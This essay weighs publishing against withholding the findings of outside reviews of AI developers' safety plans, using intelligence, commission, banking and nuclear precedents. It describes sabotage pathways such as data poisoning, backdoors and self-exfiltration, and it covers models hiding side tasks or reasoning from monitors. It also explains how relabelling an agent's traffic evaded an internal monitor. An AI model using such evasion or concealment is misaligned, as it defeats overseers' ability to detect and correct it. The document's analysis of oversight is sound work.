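# Publishing or withholding the findings of adversarial reviews of AI safety plans

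## What a review of an AI safety plan produces and who can read it

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write safety plans, which are written arguments, with evidence, that the risk from their models is acceptable. They usually publish these plans under the names "risk report" or "safety case". They have also begun to invite adversarial reviews, in which an outside person or organisation, the reviewer, tries to find where the plan fails. People in the field often call reviewers "evaluators" or "assessors".

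Every review ends in a set of findings, and there is little settled practice for deciding who may read them. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, brought in the consulting firm Accenture to examine its work from the inside. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Governments have been deciding for much longer who may read contested judgments based on secret evidence, so much of the useful vocabulary comes from intelligence work.

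### What a safety plan contains

The best early example is the report on sabotage risk that Anthropic (2025) published in October 2025, mainly about its model Claude Opus 4. "Sabotage" means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people deliberately do with a model's help. Anthropic's internal rules commit it to writing such a report once a model passes a certain capability threshold. Opus 4 had not passed it, so this report was practice. It still took six months of work, used information from hundreds of people and ran to some 60 pages, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* by its lead author, Bowman (2025).

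The top-level verdict is that the risk is very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. Three general claims about the model follow. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when instructed to. It probably has no dangerous goals that stay stable across interactions.

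Each claim has its own evidence. For the claim about hiding, Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task that it must finish without getting caught. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic added that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full ability.

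The three claims give good protection against plots that need long and careful execution, but much less against a single simple act. So Anthropic also examined nine specific pathways to catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of later models, planting backdoors in code, and copying the model to an outside server. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult step would be, then listed the factors that limit the risk and rated each one strong, moderate or weak. One easy act would be enough for the model to leak its developer's secrets onto the internet, and Anthropic rated its monitoring against this pathway as weak. The model never leaked anything in a small test of 11 staged scenarios, run ten times each, but Anthropic still named this as the pathway it was least able to rule out. It is also the pathway furthest from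 direct catastrophe. Readers can therefore learn from a published safety plan where the defences are weak, even before anyone reviews it.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that the company had reached some level of safety fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing the risk as they saw it. Anthropic has since published risk reports regularly. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage first. The August edition gives the models concerned, the mitigations and the overall level of risk for each type of risk, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

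### What a reviewer adds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined the 2025 plan and released its findings on the same day as the plan. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 is low. Most of the document explains why. The reviewers rated sixteen of the plan's claims on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and their own agreement. They agreed with fourteen and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which concerned hiding and dangerous goals.

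METR's main objection concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic had reasoned that any effective scheme to hide bad motives would have to show up in that text. METR thought a model might do simple misaligned reasoning almost instinctively, without writing it down, particularly if training had penalised it for writing such things. METR judged that this weakened the argument but did not overturn the conclusion, because Opus 4 was not capable enough for the gap to matter much.

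A reviewer also reports what evidence it saw. METR had the full text of the plan, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, unpublished test data, and written and spoken answers to its questions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the plan. METR could not publish the answers and managed to interview only one employee to check them, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

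METR also published fewer objections than it raised during the review. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final one lists 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems in the meantime. Those fixes are good for safety, but someone who reads only the final review will underestimate how much Anthropic's first draft got wrong.

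Some reviews find weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving model could use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of work. In the "holistic review" described in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a reviewer traces the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences, which is roughly what METR did in 2025. In a "robustness" assessment, the reviewer brings its own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes combining the two by having reviewers try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the outcome publicly.

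Breaking safeguards usually requires an embedded review, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw from the exercise. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from the coding tool Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. Anthropic fixed another bug from the exercise within 24 hours. Until the developer fixes a flaw like this, a description of it also explains how to evade the monitor, which is not true of METR's doubts about the chain of thought.

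The last product of a review is dissent, a written statement accompanying a joint or official conclusion in which a participant explains why it does not accept part of that conclusion. The 2025 exercise produced a mild form of it. The Stress-Testing Team and METR both endorsed the overall level of risk while doubting some of the argument. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not accept every concern of either reviewer, and published without waiting for consensus. More than a hundred signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) have since asked, as a condition of embedded review, that developers encourage reviewers to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.

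### Who may read the findings

Five groups of possible readers matter, and they run roughly from the narrowest release to the widest.

- **The developer's staff.** They need the findings in order to fix anything. Circulation can still vary a good deal inside a company, from one designated safety executive to everyone. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's technical employees could read the passages that the public could not.
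- **The developer's board, or a body like it.** A board has fewer members than the staff, but it can overrule the managers whose work the findings criticise. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies that could play this part.
- **A government body.** The same authors suggest that for a possible breach of law or an imminent threat, the reviewer could write officials a tailored and largely unredacted account.
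- **Cleared outside experts.** These are people with no post at the developer or in government who have passed some vetting and accepted a duty of confidence. METR held this position in 2025: a small team read the full draft first, and only later could the rest of its core staff see it.
- **The public**, which includes journalists, rival developers and anyone with bad intentions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted versions to everyone else.

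Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure to the public and assume that the developer's relevant staff receive the complete findings at all four.

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | Least exposure of vulnerabilities and trade secrets | No outside pressure to fix anything |
| The fact of a review | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Reviews do not take place wholly out of sight | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
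| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Some accountability, with less text to check for secrets | Outsiders cannot test the evidence |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | Readers can judge the reasoning for themselves | More exposure, slower publication, and perhaps fewer willing developers |

The contract between developer and reviewer can move a review from one level to another. Redaction is the removal of passages from a report before wider release. A redaction statement is the reviewer's public note on whether anything is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. Editorial control is the right to decide a report's conclusions and wording. A publication veto lets the developer stop all or part of a review from being published, which can reduce a planned detailed report to the bare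 fact that a review took place. A silent exit lets the developer leave without the public learning that it took part or receiving any findings.

These terms have already changed. In 2025 Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for no changes. The following year, the companies that took part in METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right of approval.

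### Terms from intelligence work

When a government classifies a document, an official assigns it a level of secrecy, and only people with the matching clearance and a need to know may read it. METR uses a small version of this system. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels, from public to siloed. At the most restricted level, the researchers directly involved discuss unreleased models only by codename.

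An estimate is an intelligence service's written judgment on a question that the evidence does not settle, such as whether a foreign state is building a weapon. In the United States, a National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgment of the country's intelligence agencies and records any agency's dissent. Declassification is the official release of secret material. A partial release may mislead, as with the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the government published without its dissents. A commission of inquiry, such as the 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints, usually after a failure, to examine the records and report on what went wrong.

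A safety plan, like an intelligence estimate, states a judgment under uncertainty and rests on evidence most readers will never see. But a government can punish leaks as crimes, while a developer relies largely on contracts and trade-secret law. A government can also order its agencies to contribute to an estimate, whereas developers have so far mostly chosen for themselves whether to let embedded reviewers in.

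### Four interests and three positions

Anthropic described three of the competing interests when it announced in October 2026 that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be "publicly accountable", but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. Information that could help malicious actors poses an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information.

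The fourth interest is the developer's willingness to admit reviewers at all. A 2026 Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it, but embedded access still depends on promises, which developers can interpret narrowly. After OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but argued it fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged in September. If developers expect every finding to become public, they may grant less access and their staff may say less to reviewers, which is known as a chilling effect.

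People who weigh these interests differently take one of three positions. The first is that reviewers should publish their findings with the reasons and evidence, leaving out only what would do specific harm. The second is that reviewers should report in full to the developer, and where necessary to its board or a government body, while the public learns little or nothing about what they found. The third is that the findings should go to a small group at once and to wider groups later, as the developer fixes the weaknesses or the information becomes less sensitive.

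## The case for publishing the findings

Most of the people who would suffer if a safety plan proved wrong do not work for the company that wrote it and cannot read its internal documents. Much of the argument for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) rests on this fact. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving her own views, writes about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop them. She writes that scientists outside the AI companies "stand to be harmed by catastrophic loss of control" but have much less to gain than company employees from going faster. These scientists currently know too little to take a full part in the debate, and she expects that if they could, the industry would strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

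Legislators have the same problem. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee in September that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". His testimony dealt with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had investigated the incident and published its findings the month before.

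Few supporters of publication want everything published. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that companies owe the public some information even about models they have not released. It asked them to disclose dangerous capabilities and their rules for managing risk, and to give whistleblowers much stronger protection. It also accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Cotra accepts that companies will remove some intellectual property from reviewers' reports.

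Publishing the findings at one company can also warn the others. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rival companies' papers and risk reports to learn how they handle practical problems such as monitoring, but who find too little detail to help much. Companies could in theory exchange the details privately, but she says that law and social convention make this very hard. That leaves publication as the main way for competitors to learn from each other.

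After METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it described how an agent could evade the monitor by changing a label. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same mistake. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. These two results give other companies little reason to assume that their own monitors are sound.

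### Checking the developer and the reviewer

A published review lets readers see how a developer reached its conclusion, which matters even when the conclusion is right. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how the model was being used. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers.

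METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. If only the verdict had been public, readers would have known that the two organisations agreed, but not that Anthropic's evidence was weak.

METR also changed how it reported objections that the developer had since dealt with. The final version of its 2025 review listed fewer problems than METR had raised during the review. In May 2026 it published both the original review and an updated one, explained the differences in an appendix, and advised readers to use the original.

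A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

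METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this doubt because an outsider had read both versions and was free to write about the difference.

Findings can lose precision when the press reports them. On the day METR published, the news agency AP (2026) reported in a one-sentence summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Most of the METR staff involved had made a narrower judgment about improvement on well-specified tasks. But anyone who doubted the news story could check it against the original the same afternoon, which is not possible when a confidential finding leaks.

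Publication also lets outsiders judge the reviewer. Cotra argues that if reviewers gave only a general judgment of a company, outsiders could hardly tell whether they had investigated well. Reviewers who have to explain their evidence and methods must satisfy other scientists, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly reviewer. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can, but she works for METR, so her opinion cannot settle the matter. A better test would be whether scientists with no tie to METR could use the report to argue for a different conclusion.

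### METR's October 2026 proposal

In October 2026 METR set out how developers could work with it to inform the public about loss of control. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR divides the work into three areas:

- **Alignment:** what the developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught.
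- **AI R&D acceleration:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

All three concern events inside the company, where outsiders can see least, often before any product reaches customers. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use.

METR insists on the right to publish a redaction statement. Such a statement prevents a developer from removing evidence unnoticed, though it does not restore the evidence.

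The developer keeps a good deal of power. It can decline to take part, and under the October terms Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Under an earlier, stricter contract, Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review but removed nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

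METR does not offer the results as an assurance of safety, partly because much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. The difficulty is clearest for alignment, where a company that records few incidents may have trained its models well or may have trained them to stop showing the signs that would worry a reviewer.

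Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. She doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI-driven research might suddenly produce much more capable systems. She thinks the companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. METR made a similar point about its earliest work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, since those exercises were informal pilots.

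### How Feynman's appendix came to be printed

Two American commissions are models for publishing findings that an institution would rather soften. The first investigated the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed the commission, with former secretary of state William Rogers as chair and the physicist Richard Feynman among its members.

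The commission traced the accident to a failed seal in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Feynman agreed, but he objected to how NASA, the American space agency, judged risk. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman asked what caused "management's fantastic faith in the machinery".

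He compared these estimates with experience. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for the early failures of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 a reasonable figure for a mature rocket, and better than 1 in 100 achievable with special care. The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
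|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate, but they fit the engineers' range and make the managers' figure look far too optimistic.

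These observations nearly came out in a weaker form. Feynman described the dispute in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), which gives only his side. His draft met resistance inside the commission, and the agreed plan was to print it as an appendix. Then Rogers wanted to add a tenth recommendation urging the government and the nation to keep supporting NASA. Feynman thought this had nothing to do with the commission's task and would weaken its criticism. He sent Rogers a telegram asking him to remove Feynman's signature from the report unless the tenth recommendation was dropped and Feynman's own text appeared unchanged.

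The commission printed Feynman's observations as Appendix F and turned the recommendation he opposed into a milder "concluding thought". He could not have blocked the report with his vote, but if he had withheld his name, the commission would have had to explain why, and Rogers wanted the commission to be unanimous.

A reviewer has some of the same leverage whenever an AI developer wants to cite the reviewer's name. The episode also shows why the details of a dissent matter. A sentence saying only that one member was more pessimistic about the risk would have been accurate, but readers could not have judged who was right without the figures.

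### How the 9/11 Commission negotiated its text

Publishing was harder for the 9/11 Commission because much of its evidence was secret. Congress and President George W. Bush created the commission by statute in November 2002, with five Republican and five Democratic members, and the statute required it to release a public version of its report. When an earlier congressional inquiry published its report in July 2003, the government withheld 28 pages about possible foreign support for the hijackers, and much of the public discussion turned to the missing pages. This gave the commission a reason to plan ahead.

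The 9/11 Commission's leaders, the Republican Thomas Kean and the Democrat Lee Hamilton, wanted a report without blacked-out passages, so the staff submitted draft chapters for security review as they finished them. This left time to settle objections by rewording. The report came out in July 2004 as a book that anyone could read in full.

Some of the source documents took longer to obtain. At first the White House let only a few representatives of the commission read the president's daily intelligence briefs, and it reviewed their notes. On 8 April 2004 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, testified in public that the brief of 6 August 2001 contained mainly historical information. Commissioners pressed for its release, and two days later the White House declassified the brief, which was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The commission printed the text in its report,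 with brackets marking the few deletions, so readers could compare it with Rice's description.

The commission also told readers where its evidence was limited. It had not been allowed to question captured members of al-Qaeda or their interrogators, and said so in a boxed note in the chapter that relied on the interrogation reports. METR's redaction statements serve a similar purpose.

The commission lost much of its influence when it closed in August 2004, because it could no longer hold hearings or demand answers. Its staff had just finished a separate study of aviation security, and the government did not release a public version until early 2005, with many passages removed.

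### How far the comparison holds

Both commissions had a public mandate. Reagan ordered government agencies to give the Rogers Commission the information it needed, and the 9/11 Commission used its subpoena power against the aviation authority and the Pentagon. NASA could not dismiss its investigators. A reviewer at an AI company has no comparable powers and has to negotiate the text of its review with a company that can end the relationship.

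Legal power did not guarantee full access either. The CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations without telling the 9/11 Commission that they existed. After this became known, Kean and Hamilton wrote in *The New York Times* in January 2008 that the agency had obstructed their investigation.

The commissions also reported after a disaster. The public already knew that something had gone badly wrong and demanded an explanation, and no official could say that criticism was premature. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a safety plan usually describes a harm that has not happened and may never happen. The AI review most like the commissions' work is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which also followed a known event.

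Timing also affects how dangerous it is to publish. NASA had redesigned the faulty joint by the time it flew another shuttle in September 1988, so a detailed account of the seal endangered nobody. AI developers keep running their models during a review, so the 9/11 Commission is a better guide. It wrote about defences still in use and accepted a security review of its report for that reason.

Their method carries over best. Both bodies started by assuming they would publish, and they required anyone who wanted something changed or removed to justify it. Feynman's appendix also shows that a joint report can include a detailed disagreement and remain coherent.

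### A guest that can only publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside reviewers such as METR continuing, employee-like access. He compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges argued that METR's staff know this and will feel pressure to "play nice", and that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight "beyond publication rights".

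Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, also questioned METR's independence and size. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts tokens from companies it reviews. It had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

METR can answer some of this. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies, cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, which should help with staffing. None of this answers the main objection, which is that METR can review companies only at their invitation.

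If, as Gyges says, METR has no enforceable powers beyond publication rights, the comparison with banking supports publishing more. A bank supervisor can keep a finding confidential because the supervisor can order the bank to act on it. If METR reports a flaw privately and the company does nothing, METR can do nothing more unless it can tell someone else. A confidential process that works well for a regulator may therefore achieve very little for a reviewer without legal authority.

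Doubts about METR's independence are another reason to publish the findings, because readers who do not trust a reviewer's judgment need to see its evidence rather than its reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that publication has this power. In May 2026 METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report along the lines of METR's updated review. It is hard to know how much the prospect of publication contributed, since Anthropic might have accepted the same criticism in private. The November review is better evidence against Gyges's prediction that METR would be lenient, because in it METR published an unwelcome judgment about Anthropic's early-warning threshold while still depending on Anthropic for access.

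But a veto or a silent exit by the reviewer would stop publication from working as a check. Heavy redaction weakens the check, because readers must then trust the reviewer, which Gyges says they should not do. Publication also needs an audience that can act. METR can inform journalists, legislators, customers and the company's own staff, but it cannot make them respond.

METR wants periodic outside assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI to become standard across the industry, and the law has begun to require part of this. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Illinois statute will require audits from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But these audits test compliance, and developers will have to publish only summaries of them. A reviewer who wants to show that a safety plan is wrong and publish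 the reasons will still need the developer's permission for access.

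## The case for keeping the findings confidential

The first argument for confidentiality is that developers may give reviewers less access and be less candid if they expect the findings to be published. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-running a developer's tests is a good way to check them, but an outsider may be unable to repeat them exactly if the techniques would reveal sensitive information or depend on the company's intellectual property. A developer risks less by explaining such techniques to someone who has promised to keep them secret.

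An engineer who thinks the company's monitoring is weak might say so in private but keep quiet if the remark could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

Supporters of confidentiality can also argue that criticism matters most to the people who can change the plan, since the public cannot retrain a model or repair a monitor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it trained versions for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining the method and recommending improvements, and OpenAI changed the final process as a result. It later published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

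Publication may also lead rivals to speed up their internal research, for example if they learn that a competitor has moved much of its computing power to such work. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such figures should sometimes go only to regulators or to outsiders who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, with the public still receiving high-level summaries.

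### Dissent inside a classified estimate

American intelligence agencies have long written blunt criticism for a small readership. The National Intelligence Council drafts each National Intelligence Estimate, and the agencies' representatives argue over the text line by line before their chiefs approve it. An agency that still disagrees adds its view to the document under its own name. Analysts used to call this "taking a footnote", though a dissent may now fill a paragraph or more of the main text.

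The National Security Act requires estimates to include the agencies' alternative views. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for all the agencies, also covers other kinds of analysis. Under the directive, significant differences of judgment "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who use the analysis. Analysts must also explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources, so a reader with the right clearance can see what a dissent is based on. Analysts who suspect political interference can take their concerns to an ombudsman.

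The president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress can therefore read the disagreement in full, but neither directive requires anyone to tell the public that it exists.

A US intelligence estimate from September 1961 shows the advantages of confidentiality. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, while the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented with a higher figure. Both were too high. Officials who read the dissent next to the majority view could discount it, but the public could not compare the two. In the late 1950s, leaked Air Force figures had helped politicians such as Senator Stuart Symington argue that the United States faced a "missile gap", which did not exist.

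This history also counts against secrecy, because the government could not easily correct the leaked figures while it kept the better ones classified. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, finally said in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

An intelligence agency can also dissent in private more safely than an AI reviewer can, because it does not need an invitation to take part. The State Department's analysts will take part in the next intelligence estimate even if their view of this one is unwelcome.

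### The legal protection for frank advice

In American law, the argument about candour underlies the deliberative process privilege, which lets federal agencies withhold documents that officials wrote before a decision as part of the discussion behind it. The privilege covers opinions and recommendations, but generally not facts that an agency can separate from them.

The Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned the related privilege for a president's conversations. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". The Court nevertheless ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial. The State Department made a similar argument about candour when it resisted a congressional subpoena for a dissent cable that diplomats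 in Kabul sent in 2021.

The 2021 Supreme Court case *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* resembles an adversarial review more closely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on the water that power stations and factories take in for cooling. Staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule would probably jeopardize protected species. Their superiors did not approve the drafts, the EPA revised its rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. When the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, the Court ruled seven to two that the agencies could withhold them.

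This is a strong example for supporters of confidential reviews, because the criticism came early and the plan changed. But the public could not judge whether the revised rule addressed all of the staff's objections. METR's 2025 review was similar, except that METR told readers how many objections it had raised before Anthropic made its changes.

The privilege is also narrower than the case for confidentiality it seems to support. It does not cover the final reasons for a decision, and an agency that adopts an internal memo as its official reasoning loses protection for that memo. In 2016 Congress limited the privilege to documents less than 25 years old and required agencies to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release. A developer that followed the same rules could keep early drafts and a reviewer's first comments private, but it would still have to publish the facts and the reasoning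 it finally relied on.

### Bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded reviewers to bank supervisors but wanted the reviewers to publish their findings with limited redactions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Bank supervisors do not publish their findings. They examine a bank, rate it from 1 to 5, and give the report to its directors and managers. Other bank regulators can read the report, but the bank may not reveal its rating to the public without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports.

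Bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential because they want bankers to be open with them and because they fear that publishing a bad rating could cause a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. An AI developer has no depositors, and the nearest equivalent is the danger of publishing a flaw in its safeguards before the flaw is fixed.

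Bank regulators have considerable power to act on their secret reports. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that examiners based inside large banks can order them to stop an activity, limit their growth or force changes in management. In extreme cases regulators can close a bank. They must also publish their final enforcement orders, so the public often learns of a problem once private pressure has failed.

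Giving findings confidentially to a regulator does not guarantee action. The Federal Reserve disclosed in April 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed the month before, about three times the number at similar banks. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it correct them in time. Depositors did not know about the findings, so they could not press the bank to change or ask the regulator why it was waiting.

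Regulators can also change what examiners are supposed to criticise. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that two of the main American bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, have raised the threshold for warnings and enforcement so that examiners concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. The FDIC's chairman says the change focuses supervision without weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. He may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check, because they do not see which problems examiners have stopped criticising.

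### Peer reviews of nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry went further and kept its reviews out of the government's hands. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work for about two weeks, and give the utility a confidential report and a rating.

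INPO cannot close a plant, but its ratings matter to plants because of how others react to them. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, and each knows that an accident at a badly run plant could damage the whole industry. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, can read INPO's reports but do not release them.

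INPO has also circulated confidential reports on accidents and near misses, which weakens the argument that companies can learn from each other's mistakes only through publication. But utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers when they built this system, whereas AI developers do. The AI developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, also does not inspect its members.

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for some of the event reports it had received from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The reports drew on interviews with plant workers who had been promised confidentiality. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering information if the government published it.

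INPO's private criticism depended heavily on the regulator for its effect, as events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, show. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then attacked the owner's recovery plan, and the company's chairman and president left early the next year.

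The nuclear regulator also publishes most of its own safety inspection reports, so people living near a plant can read one set of outside findings even though they cannot read INPO's. An AI developer's neighbours, customers and competitors usually have no such alternative if a review is kept confidential.

### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester could use its results in non-commercial research only after sending the text to OpenAI and receiving written approval. Confidential material included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date, and any work the tester had produced with that model. Findings from a model that OpenAI never released would stay confidential unless the company agreed otherwise. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester would have needed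 permission to explain publicly why it objected to them.

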